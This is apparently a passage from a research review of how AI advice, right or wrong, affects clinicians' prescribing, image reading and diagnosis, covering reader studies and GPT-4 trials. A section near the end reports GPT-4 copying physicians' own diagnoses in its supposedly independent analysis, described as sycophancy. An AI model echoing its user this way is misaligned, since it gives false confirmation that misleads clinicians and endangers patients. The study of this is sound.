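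The expert-panel standard adds more uncertainty. All five specialists came from the north-eastern United States, and the most common of their five ratings can hide considerable disagreement. Scores also depend on the rating scale. *Integrating AI Recommendations into the Pharmacologic Management of Major Depressive Disorder* (Jacobs, Perlis and colleagues, 2019), an early report on the same experiment, used panel ratings from 0 to 3. Unaided clinicians averaged 1.69, or 56% of the maximum, compared with 36% on the later scale. In both reports, wrong advice lowered scores, but neither percentage is a reliable measure of how well American psychiatrists prescribe.

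The researchers also labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so that clinicians would not judge it by the accuracy of earlier ones. The experiment therefore measured only how clinicians responded to 12 recommendations that each appeared to come from software they had not used before.

### Low trust and frequent acceptance

Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment seem to have partly noticed the bad advice, rating it slightly less helpful than the good advice (3.40 against 3.52 out of 5). But their confidence in their own choices barely changed, at 3.62 with bad advice and 3.67 with none.

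The psychiatrists in the Canadian experiment were much better at recognizing wrong advice. Maslej and colleagues had them follow one imaginary patient with depression through four visits, with a treatment recommendation at each. Two of the recommendations contradicted clinical guidelines. One of these was to lower the dose of a drug that was working. On average, psychiatrists rated the wrong recommendations 1.80 out of 5 and the right ones 3.37. Those who believed an AI had written the advice rated right recommendations lower than those who believed a psychiatrist had (3.13 against 3.61), but both groups rated wrong ones about equally low. Years of practice and familiarity with AI made no clear difference to how well they told right recommendations from wrong. However, the psychiatrists only rated the advice and did not choose treatments, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have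 followed the wrong advice.

In a pilot study, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 68 participants (59 nurses and 9 physicians) 21 short cases, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The advice was wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected the advice and rated their trust in it on a seven-point scale. They then learned whether the advice was right, and gained ten points for a good decision or lost ten for a bad one.

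Participants trusted wrong advice about 0.8 points less than right advice, but still accepted the wrong advice in half of cases (374 of 748). The researchers counted 16% of the right advice as rejected, including cases in which participants ran out of time. Among recorded answers alone, participants rejected 13% of the right advice and accepted 52% of the wrong advice.

The fifth case in each series was the first with wrong advice. In one series, average trust fell from 5.4 to 3.6 between the fourth case and the fifth, before anyone had learned that the fifth recommendation was wrong. Even so, 16 of the 34 participants accepted it.

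The averages cannot show that people knew the advice was bad and took it anyway, because those who accepted it may have been the ones whose trust stayed high. The pilot also had no unaided group, so some participants might have reached the same wrong answer without the advice. The cases mixed diagnosis with treatment, and most of the nurses would not normally make either decision on their own. The pilot does show that a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for recording what people do.

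### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Someone who doubts a recommendation still has to check it. Lyell and colleagues studied this checking in 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree, using a simulated prescribing system. In each of nine scenarios, the students entered a list of medicines for a patient. Exactly one medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. Students could consult a standard drug reference on screen.

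In three scenarios the system gave correct alerts, and in three it had no alerts and the students knew it. In the other three it both gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The students had been told beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
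|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions. But when the alerts were wrong, students did far worse than with no alerts, making more omission errors and more commission errors. The comparison with the first row makes this convincing because it provides a baseline. Almost half the students missed the danger even when they knew that nothing was checking for it, and that share rose by about 29 percentage points when the system failed to alert them.

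Neither interrupting the students nor giving them longer lists of medicines affected these errors. A separate analysis found that students who missed the dangerous medicine reported less mental effort than those who caught it, which fits relaxed vigilance better than overload.

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) used the system's log to measure how much the same students checked. In scenarios where they opened the drug reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when there were no alerts, 27% with wrong alerts and 18% with correct ones. Students who did not open the relevant page were more likely to make a mistake.

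Of the students who looked up the medicine that had set off a false alarm, 46% still left it out, although the page contradicted the warning. They may have skimmed the page or trusted the alert more than their own reading. Either way, telling people to check the advice solves only part of the problem.

The participants were students with little prescribing experience, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. Experienced doctors would probably recognise more of the dangers without looking anything up.

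### How selective treatment hides a mistake

A clinician who cannot judge the advice beforehand might still learn from what happens to patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* with two experiments, involving 105 and 118 physicians. The physicians treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

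In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". Physicians nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

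In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. Physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second.

The following example shows how this can happen. It describes what a physician who treated patients at these average rates would typically have seen among the 30 patients with each label.

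| | Experiment 1, high | Experiment 1, low | Experiment 2, high | Experiment 2, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 27 | 17 | 23 | 11 |
| Treated and recovered | 19 | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Untreated | 3 | 13 | 7 | 19 |
| Untreated and recovered | 1 | 3 | 5 | 13 |

In the first experiment, the physician expects the drug to work in "highly sensitive" patients and so gives it to nearly all of them. The physician then sees about five more recoveries in that group, as expected, but this is because the physician gave more of them a drug that works. Among treated patients, the recovery rate is about 70% in both groups (19 of 27 and 12 of 17), which is evidence against the label. To notice this, the physician must keep track of how many patients were treated as well as how many recovered.

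In the second experiment, equal numbers recover in the two groups, so that clue is missing. But the physician sees 16 "highly sensitive" patients and only 8 others recover after taking the drug, which seems to confirm both that the drug works and that the label is right. The evidence that the drug does nothing comes from the patients who recovered without it, but the physician has left only seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a reliable comparison.

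This cannot be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, physicians left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and about 13 of those patients recovered. The physicians still rated a useless drug at 47 out of 100 for that group. Physicians who gave the drug more often tended to rate it more highly, as expected under this explanation, but this may be because those who already believed in the drug used it more.

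Because of this mistake, the typical physician in the first experiment withheld an effective drug from 13 "low sensitivity" patients, six or seven of whom failed to recover as a result. In the second experiment, the mistake meant that patients took a useless drug.

Following the label at first was reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing else about the patients and nobody had told them that the AI was unreliable. In a real clinic they would have had a medical history and some knowledge of the disease. Their final rating is harder to defend, because they gave it after seeing 60 outcomes. The problem may not be specific to AI. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern in internet volunteers, without presenting the labels as an AI's work. In the first experiment with physicians, neither their attitudes to AI nor their views of this AI's reliability predicted how far they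 followed the labels.

### Mistakes that outlast the AI

A faulty AI system may continue to influence people's decisions after it is removed. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked lay participants to decide whether images of tissue showed an invented disease. Each image was a grid of dark and light cells, and the correct answer depended on which colour was in the majority. The AI's suggestions were right except for one type of image, with a 40/60 split, which it always misclassified. The task was closer to diagnosis than to treatment, but no experiment with prescribers has tested for this lasting influence as directly.

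In the second of their three experiments, people with the AI misclassified 35% of the 40/60 images, compared with 6% for people working alone. After the researchers took the AI away, the first group still misclassified 18% of these images, compared with 5% for people who had never had it. Both groups also saw new images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI were more likely to classify these the way it had classified the 40/60 images.

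In the third experiment, practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's errors. Their error rate on the 40/60 images rose from 7% to 37% when they began receiving its advice. A second group started with the AI and stopped using it halfway through, and their error rate fell only from 37% to 33%. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing that it was sometimes wrong did not stop them from adopting its errors.

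The participants had learned the rule only minutes before, and some may have concluded that the AI understood it better than they did. A psychiatrist with 20 years of practice has much firmer habits. But if the effect does occur in prescribers, some of the errors would continue after a hospital switched off a faulty system, so comparing prescribers' choices before and after the switch-off would underestimate the harm the system did.

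### Why planted error rates exaggerate or hide real harm

These experiments show that wrong advice can cause wrong choices, but they don't show how much harm a real system does, because the experimenters chose how often the advice would be wrong. They planted errors in a third of the recommendations about antidepressants, half of the scenarios with prescribing alerts, and slightly more than half of the cases in the nurses' pilot.

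In Goddard's experiment, 26 general practitioners received advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They switched from a wrong prescription to a right one in 13.1% of cases and from a right one to a wrong one in 5.2%, so their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%. If every correction came from right advice and every reversal from wrong advice, the doctors were corrected by about 19% of the right advice and misled by about 17% of the wrong advice. The following results assume the same two rates for software with other error rates.

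| Advice that is wrong | Prescriptions corrected | Prescriptions spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.8% | 0.9% | 16.9 points |
| 10% | 16.8% | 1.7% | 15.1 points |
| 30% (the experiment) | 13.1% | 5.2% | 7.9 points |
| 50% | 9.4% | 8.7% | 0.7 points |

The same doctors could therefore appear to benefit greatly from advice or hardly at all, depending on a number the experimenter picked. The result for prescribing alerts is similar: at the students' error rates, a system with alerts would prevent more dangerous prescriptions than it caused as long as it failed in no more than about 59% of scenarios.

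However, the two rates would probably not stay fixed. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people got worse at catching an automated system's failures as it became more accurate. Suppose that doctors using software with a 5% error rate were misled by its wrong advice twice as often as Goddard's were. They would still spoil only 1.7% of prescriptions, fewer than in the experiment, but each software error would be more likely to reach a patient. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore overstate the total harm and understate the chance that a rare error reaches a patient.

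Planted errors are also usually blatant. Real software may more often recommend something slightly worse than the best option, which is harder to notice but does less harm each time. It may also fail repeatedly with one kind of patient, as the AI did with the 40/60 images. And an experiment ends when the clinician chooses a treatment, while on a ward a pharmacist might question the prescription before the patient takes the first dose.

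## Reader studies of experience, anchoring and time pressure

The experiments on treatment advice leave it unclear whether experience protects clinicians from wrong recommendations. Many participants were students or nurses, and when two experienced psychiatrists choose different drugs, it is hard to say which of them chose badly. Interpretations of medical images are easier to score because a biopsy can confirm that a shadow on a mammogram was cancer, years of follow-up can rule it out, and researchers can count the tumour cells on a slide. In a reader study, clinicians with different amounts of experience interpret the same images, so researchers can compare their mistakes directly.

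### Experience and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. They gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

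| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were wrong, an inexperienced radiologist typically rated two or three of the 12 mammograms correctly, and a very experienced one rated five or six correctly. The moderately experienced group did little better than the inexperienced one, so the evidence that experience protects against wrong suggestions comes mostly from the five very experienced radiologists. They averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

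The advantage of experience also depends on how often the AI is wrong. At these accuracies, the very experienced group would be nearly 10 percentage points more accurate overall than the inexperienced group if 30% of suggestions were wrong, as in the experiment, but less than 4 points more accurate if 5% were wrong.

The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so they might have misjudged some of the 12 anyway. A British study, *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, compared readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the national breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with commercial software that marked suspicious areas. Half the readers had at least 14 years of experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* summarises the full results, which appeared in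 July 2026. When the software missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. These misses are omission errors, like those the medical students made when the prescribing system failed to warn them.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked a little less closely at the cancers the software had missed. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. These small changes may not fully explain the drop in detection. Some readers may have seen the cancer but dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it.

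When the software marked something on a cancer-free mammogram, readers unexpectedly did better, correctly clearing 39% of cases, up from 21% unaided. They may be good at dismissing false marks, or they may have become less willing to recall women for more tests by the AI round, which always came second. That reluctance would also have led them to clear more healthy women and miss more cancers.

False marks from AI software misled inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the software marked an aneurysm that was not there, the number of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable fell from 19 of 30 without the software to 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at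 19 for very experienced readers. This is the clearest evidence that experience protects readers, but it comes from only nine people.

### Advice from a machine or a colleague

Experience can mean specialist training as well as years of practice. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases with advice on screen from the start. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had written all of it, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI and the other half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

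Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had written it, but this did not affect their accuracy. What clinicians said about the advice was again a poor guide to how they used it. Both groups were nearly 40 percentage points more accurate with correct advice than with incorrect advice, whichever label it carried.

Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they accepted the wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where they received wrong advice. This group included 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors. Another 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected the wrong diagnosis both times. These figures imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of wrong advice and the other doctors about 62%, so specialist training helped a little.

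It is less clear that some doctors are by nature susceptible to wrong advice. If every radiologist had had a 50% chance of accepting each piece of wrong advice, 25% would have accepted both, close to the 28% observed. Two cases per doctor are too few to distinguish a lasting trait from chance. This may be why none of the characteristics the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, predicted who was susceptible.

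The study had no unaided group. Its scoring was generous, because a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if the alternative they proposed was also wrong. Wrong advice was particularly damaging in two cases where the abnormality lay in a known blind spot, such as behind the heart. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice may have acted as an anchor, leading doctors to look for features that fitted it. Trials of chatbots have separately tested whether doctors should form their own view before they see the advice.

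### Measuring the pull of an estimate

Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Laboratories need this figure before running some of the genetic tests that guide cancer treatment. If a sample contains too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong drug.

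The experts first estimated alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a real model that was highly accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

To estimate the pull of the advice, the researchers used a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the experts' final answers:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

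Suppose an expert first estimated 20% tumour cells and the AI then estimated 40%. Leaving out the constant, the formula predicts a final estimate of 11 + 17.6, or about 29%. One common sequencing method needs at least 25%, so the expert would now approve a sample they would have rejected without the AI.

The weight of 0.44 probably overstates the AI's influence. If experts had looked at the image again without the AI, their new estimates would still have tended to resemble the AI's, because both depend on how many tumour cells are there. A weight of 0.44 is also not necessarily a bias, since an expert should give about half the weight to an equally accurate adviser. More worryingly, the AI still shifted experts towards its estimate, though less strongly, when their own was closer to the truth.

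Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often experts moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong side after incorrect AI advice. This happened in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, which is similar to the reversal rates that Goddard and colleagues collected. But the 560 include estimates where the expert was wrong at first or the AI was right, so the rate must have been higher among those where such a reversal was possible. As with the earlier rates, some of the switches might have happened without any advice.

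The AI corrected only 29 estimates in the same way, fewer than it spoiled, yet it reduced the experts' average error from about 14 percentage points to 12. This can happen because moving an estimate from 24% to 26% can change what the laboratory does, while moving one from 60% to 50% may make it much more accurate without changing what the laboratory does. Better average accuracy therefore does not guarantee better treatment decisions.

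### Reading against the clock

The experts in the pathology study had a 10-second countdown for half the images. Under time pressure, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight they gave their own fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The AI's advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates both with and without the countdown.

The overturned estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, though not more frequent. This is plausible, since experts who rely more on a wrong number will end up further from the right one, but the difference could easily be chance because each average comes from only 19 widely varying estimates.

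Relying more on the AI under time pressure may also have been sensible, because the experts' own estimates got worse and the AI's did not. With the countdown, their unaided error rose from 13.6 to 15.3 points, while their error with the AI rose only from 11.7 to 12.2. Time limits can worsen unaided decisions far more than this. In *The PERFORM Study* (2025), trainee doctors answering questions about obstetric and gynaecological cases without AI got 73% right with unlimited time and 50% with a time limit, or 57% after the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

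It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a busy clinic. Pathologists usually feel rushed because they have too many samples, and they can spend longer on a difficult one by hurrying through an easy one. A countdown on every image prevents this. Outside medicine, some earlier experiments found that people rely more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they rely on it less.

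### Who gains from the advice

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examined how much radiologists benefit from AI overall, which is a separate question from how easily it misleads them. It used the same kind of task as the Agarwal experiment, which involved several of the same researchers. The 140 radiologists estimated the probability of 15 abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions.

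The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but their backgrounds did not predict which. The researchers combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to divide the radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less. Average error fell by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and by 0.09 in the second. The margins of error were about 0.3 points either way, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

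The quality of the prediction did matter. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the correct value, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases where it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by almost 17 points.

Yu and colleagues found no significant link between radiologists' skill and how much they benefited from AI when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, a strong but false link appeared. A radiologist who scores poorly on the unaided cases through bad luck will probably score better next time whether or not the AI helps, and so appears to have gained a lot from it. This effect can make it seem true that the weakest clinicians gain most from AI, as people often assume.

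Agreement between readers can also be a misleading measure, because readers who rely on the same software will agree more even when it is wrong. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025), a study from Singapore, found that AI improved agreement most among junior residents.

Some specialists hardly use AI advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 German dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists, who had 15 years of experience on average, rated each lesion on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malign". They then saw an AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on 5 of the 24 images.

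The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, to about 65%, whereas always following the AI would have given them 79%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right and the AI was wrong, they abandoned the right answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). They therefore rejected most of the AI's advice in these cases, and were slightly more likely to reject it when it was right. These rates depend on the scoring, which counted any rating near the middle of the slider as wrong. A dermatologist who only became less sure could therefore appear to have switched to a wrong answer.

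More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI slightly less and followed less of both its right and wrong advice. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among those with up to five years of experience and by 1.1 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. This helps to explain why the reader studies differ. If experienced clinicians discount all advice, they will do better than less experienced ones when researchers plant errors, but will gain no more overall from a system that is usually right. Pathology experts who had practised longer also relied less on the AI, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that this could lead them to ignore accurate advice.

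Experience may help clinicians judge advice better in some settings. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), medical students and primary care doctors diagnosed ear infections. The researchers scored how strongly wrong advice misled them, where a value above 1 meant that it tended to mislead. The score fell from 1.4 among students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice. A similar score for keeping one's own wrong diagnosis despite right advice also fell, from 1.1 to 0.68. The experienced doctors therefore seem to have been more selective about advice, rather than just less willing to change their minds.

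Few studies have compared clinicians by role and experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, mentions only three that suggested the safety risks differ with these factors.

### From images to treatments

When clinicians choose treatments, wrong advice probably also misleads the experienced less often than beginners, but still misleads many experienced clinicians. The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over. Even in breast imaging, a wrong category does not always lead to wrong care. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) grouped BI-RADS categories 4 and 5 because they have similar implications for management, and scored each trainee's recommended management separately from the category. If a radiologist wrongly changes a 4 to a 5 on the AI's advice, the error may make no difference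 to the patient.

A reversal rate like the pathology experts' 7% is hard to calculate when several treatments are reasonable. Researchers can still count how often a doctor accepts a dangerous recommendation, but they need other doctors to judge which recommendations are dangerous. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, which used simulated sepsis patients, doctors who tested the cases in advance agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of recommendations as safe or unsafe. However, the researchers chose typical cases, and doctors would probably agree less about unusual patients.

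Experience could also matter more when choosing treatments than when reading images. A radiologist and an AI usually look at the same picture, whereas an experienced family doctor is more likely than a new one to know a decisive fact about the patient that the software doesn't have. But habit can lead an experienced doctor to reject a better drug, and reading images gives little opportunity for that mistake.

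Finally, doctors can often correct a treatment later. The doctors in the sepsis simulation prescribed fluid and blood-pressure drugs for only the next hour, after which a real patient's response would help to guide the next dose. A wrong first dose may therefore do less harm than a missed cancer, which might not be found for years. Later correction does not help with an operation or a drug that causes immediate harm. Even when a dose can be adjusted, the doctor may make only small changes to the software's proposed starting dose, so the software would still influence later doses.

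## Randomised trials of chatbot assistance

A chatbot can give a doctor a whole plan, with tests, drugs, follow-up and reasons, and answer questions about it, whereas image-reading software gives a radiologist a mark or a number. Researchers have tested chatbot help by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without it, to see its advice earlier or later, or to receive good or bad advice. Most of these trials use written cases and concern diagnosis, but one deals directly with management.

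### Management decisions with and without GPT-4

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 92 American physicians had an hour to work through up to five cases. About three quarters were fully qualified and the rest were in specialist training. All could use their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4, the model then behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

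The cases came from real patients and unfolded in stages, and physicians could not change an answer after learning what happened next. In one case, a 72-year-old develops atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, after gallbladder surgery. The physician has to decide which tests to order, whether to start a blood thinner and how to monitor the patient after discharge. For each case, five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers and the points each was worth. The atrial fibrillation case was worth 23 points, and one strong response earned 21 while one weak response earned 8.

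Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it. After allowing for differences between physicians and between cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The experts made the lists as thorough as they could, so neither score is a pass or a fail. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case.

GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so there was no sign that physicians with GPT-4 did better than GPT-4 alone. However, there were only 25 responses from GPT-4 alone, and the true difference could plausibly range from physicians with GPT-4 scoring 9 points lower to scoring 7 points higher.

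### Longer answers and harmful ones

The scoring gave points for good answers but did not deduct any for bad ones. For the patient with atrial fibrillation, a physician who proposed four sensible steps and a drug that would be dangerous for this patient would score higher than one who proposed only three of those steps.

A chatbot makes it easy to write more, and longer answers scored higher, by about 0.3 points for every 100 characters. Adjusting for length reduced GPT-4's gain to 3.7 points, though that adjustment may go too far, since some answers were longer because they contained more good ideas. Adjusting for time spent left a gain of 5.4 points, so the extra two minutes probably explain little of it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues suggest that a future trial should include a group asked to pause and think again without a chatbot.

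One member of the research team, who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4, also rated every response for potential harm.

| Rating | Responses with GPT-4 | Responses without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium likelihood of harm | 8.5% | 11.4% |
| High likelihood of harm | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Possible harm mild to moderate | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Possible harm severe, including death | 7.7% | 7.5% |

The ratings show no clear difference, but they rely on one person's judgement. GPT-4 could also have prevented some dangerous plans and prompted others, leaving the totals similar.

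### Revising a decision about chest pain

A separate trial tested whether physicians change their minds after seeing a chatbot's advice, and whether the patient's race or sex affects this. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed each of 50 American physicians a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered questions about urgency, risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers.

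Accuracy, judged against clinical guidelines, rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the White man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman. The advice therefore changed decisions by about the same amount for both patients, and the gap between the two groups stayed at about 15 points.

That gap might reflect chance differences between small groups of physicians. The patients differed in both race and sex, so the trial could not separate the two effects. It could also have missed a modest difference in how physicians used the advice. No group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the case.

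### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

The physicians in the chest-pain trial always answered before seeing the AI's advice. One argument for this order is that seeing the advice first could anchor a doctor's judgement. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly.

In a trial with 70 physicians, researchers instructed GPT-4 to analyse a case, compare its conclusions with the physician's and comment on the differences. Of the physicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own answers. The other 43 answered alone first, then gave the AI the case and their answers, and finally kept or revised those answers. The cases were mainly about diagnosis, but physicians also proposed next steps for investigating the patient.

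| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who saw the AI second. Scores were higher than this whether physicians saw the AI first or second. The three-point difference between the orders could have been due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 points better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the part of the score that covered the final diagnosis and next steps.

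Some of that advantage may have come from problems in running the trial. All six physicians who did not follow the instructions, for example by pasting in the case without their answers, were in the AI-second group. The AI also failed to display its comparison of the two analyses in 10% of that group's cases. The AI usually gave good answers, so any order that led physicians to rely on it more would tend to raise their scores, and the result might have been different with less accurate advice.

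AI advice sometimes made answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps (out of four) rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 (8%) and stayed the same in 83. The rises totalled 102 points and the falls 13, but a lost point might mean an unnecessary blood test or a missed emergency, and the trial did not measure which.

The earlier diagnostic trial by some of the same researchers gave physicians ordinary GPT-4 and found no significant improvement. Everett and colleagues credit their redesigned system for the better result, since GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials. But physicians were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and only 8% of those in the later one had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier one.

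*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) had compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it. The same attachment could explain why physicians in the later trial benefited less from good advice when it came after their own answer.

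### When the AI copies the doctor

Asking the doctor to go first can also change the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to complete its own analysis before considering the doctor's answers, but its input already included those answers. They suspected from the transcripts that the answers had influenced its analysis.

To check whether the physician's answers had influenced the AI's supposedly independent list, the researchers examined 29 cases from each group. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases. When it had not, its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The sample covered only two of the six vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses, 14 cases against one, is hard to attribute to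 chance.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. One likely cause is training models on human ratings of their answers, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

An AI that copies the doctor's diagnoses is less useful as a second opinion. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia, heart failure or a blood clot in the lung, but the patient has a rare inflammatory disease. The AI might list that disease if given only the case. If it repeats the doctor's three ideas instead, the doctor misses the suggestion and may take the agreement as confirmation. In the trial, 97% of the AI-second group said that seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their own list.

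Software can avoid much of this problem by finishing its analysis of the case before it receives the doctor's answer, even if the doctor decides first.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Unlike these trials, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately gave some physicians wrong advice. Sánchez cites this trial as evidence about AI training. The researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had learned how to evaluate an AI's answers in their 20-hour course, to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. The physicians could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

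*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies linked to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the connection between nerves and muscles. The AI instead diagnosed ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. A physician could have noticed this by comparing the advice with the case.

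Physicians given advice with planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given advice without them. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the first group's recommendations contained errors, the difference on those three cases may have been about 28 points.

Wrong advice explains only part of this difference, because the comparison group was also helped by good advice on the same three cases. Good advice raised scores by 7 to 10 points in Everett's trial. If it had about the same effect here, the wrong advice left physicians roughly 20 points below what they would have scored alone. This estimate is rough because the two trials used different physicians and cases, and Qazi's trial had no unaided group.

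In 2023, Sarah Jabbour led an experiment that measured clinicians' diagnostic accuracy with and without AI predictions. Bihorac reports that the 457 American clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate than when unaided if they saw systematically biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to help.

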